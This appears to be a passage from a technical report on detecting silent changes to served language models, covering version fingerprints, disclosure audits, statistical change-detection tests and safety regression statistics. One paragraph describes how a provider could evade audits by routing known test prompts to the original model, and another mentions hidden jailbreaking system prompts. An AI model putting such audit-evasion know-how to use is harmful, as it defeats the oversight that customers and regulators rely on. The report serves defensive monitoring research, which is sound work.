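Even the most stable snapshot returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one appeared in fewer than one in five replies. A tester who recorded the fingerprint during an evaluation would usually see a different one on the next request. Ristea and Mavroudis are therefore right that the fingerprint can't be used to confirm that a later user has reached the tested system.

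The readings do not show that OpenAI changed the weights of its snapshots. The company is very unlikely to have retrained a 2024 model 129 times in two months. Much more likely, many groups of servers with different hardware or software versions were running the same weights at the same time. OpenAI has not published exactly what makes the fingerprint change, and Ristea and Mavroudis do not report whether replies differed between fingerprints. They define a name as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, and it is unknown whether the 129 configurations differed in ways that affect refusals.

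Shared fingerprints can also suggest which snapshot an alias points to. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, and `gpt-4.1` shared 156 with its April 2025 snapshot, as expected if each alias pointed to that snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no fingerprints with any other name, so a tester with a list of known fingerprints could have noticed if OpenAI had redirected `gpt-4o` to the November snapshot. The fingerprint field may be more useful for detecting that an alias has moved than for confirming that a snapshot has stayed the same.

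OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer Responses API, so developers will soon be unable to use it for either purpose.

### Tying a safety report to a served model

Suppose the weights behind a pinned name never change. A customer who wants to rely on a published safety report still needs to know that the report describes the snapshot with that name. Abraham and Bucknall call the full set of links between a report and a served model a *chain of custody*. Their Silent Updates Scorecard checks for these links, and for other kinds of disclosure, at nine companies that offer their own models and seven hosts. These are some of the results for the nine companies:

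| What the company provides | Companies |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of names that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to tie a served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |

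Most of the companies publish test results for their models but don't say which API model names the results apply to. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The card doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced the scores, so even a developer who pins that version can only assume that they apply to it.

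Anthropic is the only company that names the tested snapshot. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version. Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit, because some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest result is cautious, since it is more likely to overstate than understate what the released model can do, but those figures do not describe the model that customers use.

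The gap is wider where a company keeps one name for successive models. DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` pointed to ten documented releases in nineteen months. Chatbots are the least transparent. None of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using, so a regulator who sees a harmful reply in the chatbot can't tell which API version, if any, would have produced it.

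Contracts can also discourage outsiders from checking. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere does so explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI use broader clauses about competing products, which may or may not cover an independent researcher's safety test. Because the count includes both kinds of clause, it probably overstates how many companies would object to such a test.

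A single rater scored all the companies. Another author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so we don't know how often two raters would have agreed. This matters most for judgement calls such as Anthropic's partial credit. The zeros are more reliable, because the researchers searched documentation and archived pages for counterexamples and would have had to miss a public feature at all nine companies. The Scorecard covers only disclosure, so OpenAI's 23 points out of 37 and Meta's 8 don't mean that OpenAI's models change less or refuse more reliably. Abraham and Bucknall also propose triggers for when a company should disclose a change or test again.

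A second audit reached a similar conclusion. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reviewed the public documentation of seven developers and six hosts. It looked for a named version of the evaluated model, an API identifier for the version being served, and a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow the old safety claims. None of the 13 companies provided all three. Both audits rely mainly on public documents, so they are good evidence of what companies disclose but can't show how carefully the companies track versions internally.

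The ICML paper adds four small tests of deployed systems, each of which found a way that behaviour can vary:

- **Type of response:** a model can steer a conversation towards safety without refusing.
- **Endpoint:** DeepSeek V3 behaved differently at different endpoints, the addresses to which developers send requests.
- **Language:** a single deployment behaved differently depending on the language of the prompt.
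- **Time:** the researchers repeated prompts for 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness, and the observable behaviour still varied.

The paper presents these tests as illustrations, and they do not establish how common such variation is or what causes it. The language differences, for example, could come from the model itself, in which case pinning would not remove them. If the variation over 30 days came from new weights, a pin should have prevented it, but it could also have come from a new filter or the ordinary effects of batching. An outsider cannot tell these causes apart without a public record of the configuration.

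### One model at several hosts

A model's name is an even weaker guide when several companies serve the model. In *Choosing a model*, Anthropic promised in October 2025 that Claude models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform. That promise covers the model, but hosts still make their own choices about the rest of the system.

Pinning a model version doesn't guarantee the numerical precision at which the model runs. Together AI discloses how it compresses each model, and it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in its original MXFP4 format. Groq serves the same model without disclosing the precision. A different format could change how often the model refuses, so a Groq customer can't assume that the results of a safety test run at Together AI apply to Groq's version.

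Hosts also add filters. Azure filters content by default for GPT-5 models, but OpenAI's own API does not. A business that moved from Azure to OpenAI would keep the same weights but lose a layer of protection unless it added its own filter. If it moved from OpenAI to Azure, the extra filter might block harmless requests that used to go through.

A model's retirement date can differ by months between its developer's API and a cloud host. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Cohere withdrew one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Bedrock planned to serve it for another eleven months. Longer availability on a host helps researchers who need to repeat an old test, but it also means that people may still be using a model after its developer has announced its retirement.

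A model's name can also depend on the service that hosts it. According to AWS's *Available models*, Amazon offers Claude through Bedrock, which adds the prefix `anthropic.` to each name, and through a separate service that uses Anthropic's names unchanged. On Bedrock, another prefix affects where the model runs. A request for `us.openai.gpt-6-astra` stays within the United States, while one for `global.openai.gpt-6-astra` can go to other regions. Testers should therefore record the full identifier and the host, since "GPT-6 Astra on Amazon" describes more than one configuration.

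Differences between hosts can affect how a model refuses. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the name is not the model*, compared two routes to a model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different hosts. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the tester's system prompt, which never happened on the other route. The host may have added a hidden instruction, or the model may have invented the rule. The post reports a single informal experiment, but it illustrates why a model's explanation for a refusal is poor evidence of how the model is configured.

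A model's developer can check other hosts more systematically by comparing them with its own service. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open model Kimi K2, publishes a vendor verifier that sends the same requests to Moonshot's API and to other hosts, then compares the tool calls. This can expose a host whose copy handles tools badly, but it does not measure refusals, so a host could pass and still serve a version that is easier to misuse.

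Replicate, a model host, already offers a much more exact form of pinning. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available under their own hashes. Someone who publishes a safety test can include the hash, and a reader can later request exactly the same version, bit for bit. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that a commercial service can offer exact pinning, and that providers who don't are choosing not to. The argument is strongest for open models, where outsiders may also be able to download the files and calculate the hash themselves. For a closed model, a hash would at least let customers notice when a provider announces a different version. They would still have to trust the provider to run the files that match the hash, unless the hardware could produce proof of what it ran (attestation).

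## How can outsiders detect that a served model has changed?

Most providers offer nothing like Replicate's hashes, so outsiders have to infer changes from the model's replies. Even an unchanged model gives different replies to the same prompt, so comparing a saved reply with a later one doesn't show whether the model has changed. Researchers have developed statistical tests that distinguish real changes from this normal variation, and the cheapest costs less than a dollar a year to run.

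### Why identical requests get different replies

Random sampling is one reason an unchanged model can respond differently to the same request. If a model opens with a refusal 73% of the time and otherwise complies, two identical requests will get different openings 39% of the time.

Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but replies can still differ because computers round numbers after every step, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

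The number of requests in a server's batch can affect the order of the additions in such sums. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies this as the reason a single graphics chip gives varying results. Successive requests are also likely to reach different machines, whose hardware and software add further differences. When two tokens are nearly tied, these variations can change which one the model chooses, and therefore the rest of the reply. Horace He proposed software whose results don't depend on the batch size, but the provider would have to adopt it.

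### Logprob tracking

Some APIs can return log probabilities (logprobs), the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. These reveal much more than the chosen token alone. They also fluctuate, though. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt for two weeks in August 2025, each token's logprob moved up and down around a steady average. Their method, logprob tracking, tests whether that average has shifted:

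1. Send the prompt "x" and request one token of output with its logprobs. Repeat this several times to get a reference sample.
2. Do the same again later.
3. Average each token's logprob within each sample. APIs return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so if a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest logprob in that reply.
4. Calculate the average distance between the two sets of averages. If *n* tokens appeared and token *i* has the averages *aᵢ* before and *bᵢ* after, then

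$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i - b_i|$$

5. Run a permutation test. Mix the replies from both samples, split them at random into two groups of the original size and recalculate *S*. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an *S* at least as large as the real one.

In this invented example, two tokens appear and each sample has four replies:

| Token and period | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Average |
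|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It", before | −0.48 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.50 |
| "It", after | −0.58 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| "Hello", before | −1.22 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.18 | −1.20 |
| "Hello", after | −1.02 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

The averages moved by 0.10 and 0.20, so *S* is 0.15. Eight replies can form two groups of four in 70 ways. Only two of these, the real split and the same split with the groups swapped, give an *S* as large as 0.15. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below the usual cutoff of 0.05. With three replies in each sample, the p-value could not have been lower than 0.10, however large the change.

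To measure how well logprob tracking works, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open models with up to 8 billion weights and made 58 altered versions of each by fine-tuning it, deleting weights or adding random noise. Many of the changes were deliberately tiny, such as one step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. They tested logprob tracking against model equality testing, which compares samples of longer replies, and against a method that repeatedly asks 100 algebra questions from MMLU and compares the scores.

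The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume one round of requests an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Each test used ten rounds, so a monitor on this schedule would need about ten hours of data after a change. The accuracy intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is much more certain than the difference in accuracy. Logprob tracking reliably detected a change when only about one weight in a thousand was missing, while model equality testing needed half to be missing. All three methods had trouble detecting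 LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning.

The TinyChange benchmark contains no quantized copies, so it does not test whether logprob tracking can detect quantization. Tracking would probably detect a 4-bit build, because almost every weight is altered.

### 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They had no record of real changes to check against, so they used a strict rule. They compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the next and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

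They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. These models made up most of the sample, but that explains only part of the difference. Endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three changes in a combined 11.3 years of observation, or about one every four years per endpoint. Those from the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about one a year. Someone who chooses an open model because its weights are public and fixed may therefore get a less stable service than a customer of OpenAI.

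Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about some of the earlier changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, showed no changes. But when Ristea and Mavroudis monitored that snapshot in spring 2026, it returned 129 different values of OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` field. The two results cover different periods, so OpenAI may have changed its systems more often in 2026. But both results could be correct even for the same week, because the methods detect different things.

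A fingerprint can change when any part of the backend changes, even if the replies stay the same. Logprob tracking can detect only changes in the probabilities of the first token after "x". If many groups of servers handle requests in turn, each set of 24 readings comes from a mixture of them, so the average barely moves.

The strict rule also misses small changes. An *S* of 1.0 means the typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The example above, with an *S* of 0.15, passed the permutation test but would not have counted as a change in the monitoring. The result for OpenAI is good evidence that it did not replace these models with noticeably different ones in 2025, but weaker evidence that it made no small adjustments. The result also doesn't extend to other companies that serve OpenAI's models, since one of the 37 suspected changes was to GPT-4o on Azure.

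### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a test that needs only text, which is all that most APIs return. The tester sends each of 25 prompts ten times to both the API and a trusted reference, such as a copy of the published weights, and compares the replies. To check a closed model for changes over time, the tester can compare the API's new replies with its earlier ones.

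The test then counts how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. Suppose that, of 50 positions, two reference replies match at 20 on average, two API replies also match at 20, and a reference reply matches an API reply at only 17. The distance between the sources, before rescaling, is

$$20 + 20 - 2 \times 17 = 6$$

If both sources served the same model, this distance would be close to zero. As in logprob tracking, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups to estimate how large a distance arises by chance.

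The *power* of a test is the chance that it flags a model that really differs. Gao and colleagues found that power against 4-bit copies depended heavily on the model. It was 89% for Mistral 7B, 93% for Llama 3 8B and 100% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 63% for Phi-3 Mini and 12% for Gemma-2 9B. The false alarm rate was about 5%, so the test barely detected the 4-bit Gemma. For these figures, the test compared tokens. Commercial APIs often return plain characters, which lowers the power unless the tester collects more replies. The AUC on TinyChange is low because its changes are much subtler, so it does not contradict these results.

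In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta published. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. On one set of prompts, the replies from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

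The researchers could not determine why these endpoints differed. Possible causes include quantization, a changed sampling setting or a bug. Together AI disclosed that it quantized models, yet its endpoints passed every test, so passing doesn't show that a host serves the original weights. Percy Liang, one of the three authors, co-founded Together, though the company did not see the results before publication. The findings are more than two years old, and these hosts may serve their models differently now.

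Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since made text-only audits much cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, they ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices helps to identify them. An audit uses 250 requests spread over five questions and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. It detected most of the complete swaps among 16 models, including closed ones. The method requires an endpoint the tester trusts, usually the developer's own, and a change of settings can trigger an alarm even if the model is the same.

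The trusted endpoint used as a reference can also change. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. After nine weeks, one of its eleven reference endpoints, for a large Qwen3.5 model, disagreed with its earlier answers 7.8% of the time, up from 1.7%. A result this extreme would occur by chance in at least one of eleven endpoints about 23% of the time, but the same shift appeared on the developer's official API.

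### Comparing a host with a copy of the weights

A tester who can run an open model on their own hardware can use the model's probabilities even if the host returns only text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the host and collects one reply to each. The tester's own copy answers each prompt 100 times, then scores all the replies, including the host's, by how far down its list of likely next tokens each token came.

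The last step is to rank the host's reply to each prompt among the 100 local ones. If the host is running the same model, its reply is equally likely to take any rank, so about ten of the 100 prompts should produce a rank in the top tenth. If 30 do, the host's replies tend to be stranger than the original model's, and the host is probably running something else.

Zhu and colleagues tested hosts that sent anything from none to all of their requests to a 4-bit copy, and averaged the power over these shares:

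| Model | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 |

Power would be higher than these averages against a host that always uses the 4-bit copy. The rank-based test was clearly better only for Gemma, which was again the hardest to detect. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies. A hidden system prompt that jailbreaks the model would weaken refusals more than the other changes, and both tests were far better at detecting it. The rank-based test's average power against it was between 0.86 and 0.90 for all six combinations of model and prompt.

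The rank-based test is also less sensitive to trivial differences than model equality testing. On one live host, model equality testing flagged Mistral 7B every time because the API left out the space at the start of each reply. Once the researchers restored the space, it flagged the model only 21% of the time.

Both tests are weaker against a host that sends only a small share of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this case. It notes that honest hosts also differ, because they choose their own temperatures and repetition penalties. These settings make every reply slightly more or less likely, whereas a substitute model produces a few replies that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write.

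For each reply, the tester's copy of the model adds up the surprise of every token (its negative logprob), subtracts the total it would expect from its own writing, and divides by the standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{\text{actual surprise} - \text{expected surprise}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If a reply has a total surprise of 58, and the expected total is 40 with a standard deviation of 5, *z* is 3.6. The software first finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch centre on zero, which cancels most of the effect of the host's settings. It then counts the replies with a *z* above 3. For short replies from one of the two models tested, it raises an alarm if there are more than seven in 200. The researchers set the limit of seven by running the real model under 18 plausible configurations.

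An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU. When a host replaced 10% of its replies, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 cases. It wrongly flagged endpoints that were serving the claimed model no more than 6.9% of the time. It performed worst on long replies from the previous version of the same model, where it missed one deployment almost entirely.

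After adjusting the rank-based test and model equality testing to tolerate the same range of honest settings, Mei and colleagues found that both had zero power against 10% substitution. The 18 configurations include 4-bit weights, so API-TAIL largely treats quantization as legitimate. On short replies, it flagged hosts that used a 4-bit format in at most 1.3% of audits. It suits customers who want to check that they are getting the model they pay for. Model equality testing or the rank-based test would be better for someone who wants to know whether an old safety test still applies, since they may also need to detect quantization.

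### Prompts with two equally likely answers

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes from text alone, with sensitivity close to that of methods that use logprobs. They look for prompts, which they call border inputs, where two tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the response. At a temperature of zero, even the slightest change to the model breaks the tie. Quantization can flip borderline refusals for the same reason.

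To find border inputs, the tester sends random one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. Rounding and batching noise make exact ties for the most likely token common in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen. The tester samples five of these prompts 50 times each for reference, and later sends each one three more times.

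Suppose a check sends each of five prompts three times, and each prompt originally had two equally likely answers. An unchanged model would give the same answer all three times on about a quarter of the prompts. It would do so on all five only about once in a thousand checks, so seeing no variation is strong evidence that something has changed.

On a harder version of TinyChange with nine models, this method had an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. At the same price, model equality testing reached only 0.61, and raising that to 0.88 would have cost $67 a year. Logprob tracking was still slightly more accurate. Like the original benchmark, the new version covered fine-tuning, pruning and noise.

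The researchers found border inputs on about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. They had already monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a redirect on 29 January of the name of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. This is better evidence than the 2025 monitoring, since at least one alarm matches a known change. The sample favoured cheap endpoints, so the rate may not apply to the leading commercial models.

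The next table compares the main methods. "Reference" means what the tester compares the API's replies with.

| Method | Reference | Requests per test | Cost | Against a 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Earlier logprobs | 10 | $0.14 a year | Not in its benchmark |
| Border inputs | Earlier replies | 15 | $2.20 a year | Not in its benchmark |
| Model equality testing | Earlier replies or a trusted copy | 250 | Under $1 per audit | Power of 12% to 100%, depending on the model |
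| Rank-based test | Open weights, run locally | 100 | 100 API replies plus 10,000 local ones | Average power of 39% to 64% |
| API-TAIL | Open weights, run locally | 200 | Under $0.16 plus 2–8 minutes of chip time | Mostly tolerated by design |

### How a change can escape detection

The cheapest method needs logprobs, and in 2025 Chauvin and colleagues found that only 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

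A dishonest provider could keep a list of known test prompts, send those to the original model and send everything else to a cheaper one. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that this defeats any audit with a fixed public set of prompts, and that a secret set only delays the problem, because the provider can learn it from repeated use. A test that sends a lone "x" every hour is easy to spot. The rank-based test and API-TAIL are harder to evade because they use prompts from real conversations. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider caught cheating in this way would suffer more than one that had failed to announce an update. Most documented cases are routine changes, which the provider has no reason to hide from a test.

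Outsiders can miss a change even when nobody is hiding it. When Anthropic loosened its biology filter in August 2026, the model's replies to the prompt "x" and to a question about its favourite colour would not have changed. To detect a change in a filter, a tester has to send prompts that the filter might block.

More often, a test raises an alarm but the tester can't tell from it whether the model has become less safe. The provider may have weakened the model's refusals, strengthened them or altered the spacing of its replies. One of the 37 suspected changes altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, probably because the software that splits text into tokens had changed slightly.

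The size of the difference is a poor predictor even of ordinary performance. Wu and colleagues compared seven routes to DeepSeek models and found that a route's average distance from the reference had little relationship to its score on difficult science questions. Routes with occasional extreme deviations did worse on long programming tasks, but seven routes are too few to establish a pattern.

Testers can make change detection more relevant to safety by including harmful requests among the prompts. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran model equality testing on unofficial resellers of commercial models, using prompts that included harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. A difference on those prompts at least shows a difference in how the model replies to harmful requests. But the test can't show whether the reseller's model refuses more or less,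 and the researchers warn that passing it doesn't certify that a reseller serves the real model. Lightweight monitoring, which can run every hour, is therefore most useful for triggering a full safety test when it detects a change.

### Proof that needs the provider's help

With the provider's cooperation, a customer could get direct evidence of what produced a reply. Ristea and Mavroudis describe two ways to do this. One is *hardware attestation*, in which the provider runs the model inside a protected area of the chip that even the machine's operator can't secretly alter. When the system starts, the hardware records a code calculated from the weights and the serving configuration, so changing any recorded component changes the code. The hardware then signs each reply with a key tied to that record. A customer can check the signature against the configuration that a safety report describes,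 without seeing the weights.

Attestation would link a safety report to the served model, which outside testing cannot do. It would also detect a new model that the provider has tuned to imitate the old one on known test prompts. However, customers have to trust that the provider set the system up correctly, and the protection fails if the provider controls the whole attestation process. Attestation also covers only the components that the provider includes in the record. If a filter runs elsewhere, the provider can loosen it and the signature will still match.

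Ristea and Mavroudis say cost is the main obstacle to attestation. At commercial scale, attestation needs suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a system for managing cryptographic keys, which AI services do not yet have.

The other approach is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical demonstration that a particular model produced a reply, which anyone can check without learning the model's weights. It requires less trust in the hardware but far more computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights. By 2024, according to Chauvin and colleagues, a system called zkLLM could produce a proof for a language model with 13 billion weights in several minutes. Proofs were getting faster quickly, so the 2024 figure may overstate the time needed now, but even a minute per reply would be far too slow for a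 chatbot.

Other checks need less computation but give less certainty. In TOPLOC, a 2025 method, the provider attaches a compact summary of the model's internal calculations, which a checker with the same weights can compare with its own. In Token-DiFR, a checker who has the weights and the random seed used for a reply can generate the reply again and see whether the tokens match, apart from the few that rounding might change. Any host of an open model could offer this today by accepting a seed from the customer and using it to generate the reply. For a closed model, only someone with access to the weights could run the check, such as an auditor authorised by the developer.

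## How can a deployer tell a loss of safety from chance?

When one of these monitors raises an alarm, or a provider announces an update, a deployer can repeat the safety test. The new score will almost never match the old one exactly, so the deployer has to work out whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

Suppose a deployer sends the same 500 harmful prompts to the old and new versions of a model. A judge counts a reply as a failure if it provides what was asked for. The old version fails on 10 prompts (2.0%) and the new one on 22 (4.4%). The failure rate has more than doubled, but the versions differ by only 12 failures.

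### Counting only the prompts that changed

Matching the results prompt by prompt gives more information than the two totals. Here, six prompts fail with both versions:

| | New version safe | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 474 | 16 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 6 |

The 480 prompts with the same result don't help to decide which version is safer. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the 20 that changed. If the two versions were equally safe, each of these prompts would be as likely to get better as to get worse, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact form of the test calculates how often 20 tosses would split 16 to 4 or more unevenly:

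$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 20 + 190 + 1140 + 4845}{2^{20}} = \frac{12{,}392}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.012$$

The numbers in the numerator count the ways to get zero to four improvements, and doubling their sum includes splits at least as uneven in the other direction. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 85 comparisons, so the new version is probably less safe on prompts of this kind.

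An unpaired test ignores which prompts failed. It pools the 32 failures in 1,000 replies into a rate of 3.2% and divides the difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{0.044 - 0.020}{\sqrt{0.032 \times 0.968 \times \left(\frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{500}\right)}} \approx 2.16$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.03, weaker evidence than the paired test gives from the same replies. The paired result also depends on how many prompts failed both times. If all ten old failures had persisted, there would have been 12 new failures and no fixes, with a p-value of 0.0005. If none had persisted, there would have been 22 new failures and 10 fixes, with a p-value of 0.05. A deployer has to keep the label for every prompt because the published totals fit all three cases.

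Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which tests only for losses. It halves the p-value to 0.006 here, but the deployer has to choose it before seeing the results. They applied the test to the accuracy of compressed models on 25,282 questions. Quantizing the KV cache of Llama 3.1 8B changed the score on 9.0% of the questions and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, with a p-value of 0.00002. An 8-bit build of the same model changed nearly as many scores (8.7%), but gains at least offset losses, so accuracy did not fall.

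### What a small test can't show

A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out a low failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300 prompts in a test. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, which is 1% for 300 prompts.

Distinguishing two low rates takes far more prompts. For an unpaired test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed for each version is about

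$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

If the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, the unpaired formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts. In a paired design, churn roughly replaces the 0.0295. If half of the old failures persist, churn is 2% and about 1,600 prompts are enough. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) recommends calculating sample sizes from observed churn, and found that the correction to the unpaired formula ranged from 2.3-fold to 14.7-fold. Pairing saves less for rare safety failures than for exam questions, because a failure rate near zero leaves less variation to remove.

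Deployers can also save money by dropping prompts whose results never change between runs. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times, with some randomness in its answers, on a large exam benchmark, then removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the questions on which two compressed versions differed from the original. The method suits quantized models better than provider updates, which often change answers that were not borderline.

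### "No significant difference" is not "no change"

Suppose the deployer had used only 100 prompts and found three that got worse and one that got better. The failure rate would have risen by 2 points, almost as much as in the larger test, but the p-value would be 0.63. A report could not conclude from this that the update made no difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, point out that such a result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the test was too small or too noisy to detect one.

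To support a claim of "no change", the deployer needs an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference small enough to ignore. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases it on the smallest effect that would matter. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) adds that researchers must set the margin before they see the data. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference and check whether the whole interval lies within the margin.

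For the test with 500 prompts, the standard error of the shift is

$$\frac{\sqrt{20 - 12^2/500}}{500} \approx 0.89 \text{ percentage points}$$

The shift is 2.4 points, with a 90% interval of 0.9 to 3.9 points (1.645 standard errors either way). This interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at 5%, the usual procedure for equivalence. With a margin of 5 points, the two versions count as equivalent, even though McNemar's test found a significant difference. The results don't conflict, because the new version is probably worse, but by less than 5 points. That margin would be too wide for a system with a 2% failure rate, since it would allow the rate to reach almost 7%.

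Kaya used a 5-point equivalence margin for quantized models that complied far more often. In the forced-start test, the judge's labels showed the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B to be equivalent to the original, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0 points. Kaya's own labels covered fewer replies and gave a wider interval, from −9.1 to +10.7. Neither set of labels showed a significant shift, but only the judge's were precise enough to rule out one larger than 5 points.

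A deployer who worries only about losses can use a *non-inferiority* test, which checks only the loss side of the interval. A strict margin still requires many prompts. With 4% churn and no true change, about 2,500 prompts give an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 1 percentage point.

### Replies that vary from run to run

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often chance alone changes a refusal. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 replies. Across the five seeds at a single temperature, the range was 5% to 12% even with greedy decoding, and 13% to 24% at a temperature of 1.0.

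Some of this instability comes from responses that switch between refusing and partly answering. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of unstable prompts fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Instability also varied by topic. By a stricter definition, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A test with many copyright prompts will therefore give noisier results.

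Repeating each prompt helps, especially at high temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0, the label of a single reply matched the majority label of five replies 90.3% of the time, and the majority label of three replies matched it 94.8% of the time. But asking 100 prompts five times each gives less information than asking 500 different prompts once, because replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. The deployer should average the replies to each prompt before comparing versions. Kübler and colleagues provide a permutation test for such averages.

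Labelling each prompt by the majority of its replies can also hide occasional unsafe ones. Larsen calculated that a user would typically need about two attempts to get a compliant reply from a prompt that had produced at least one. If attackers can retry freely, the deployer should also count the prompts for which any of several replies is unsafe.

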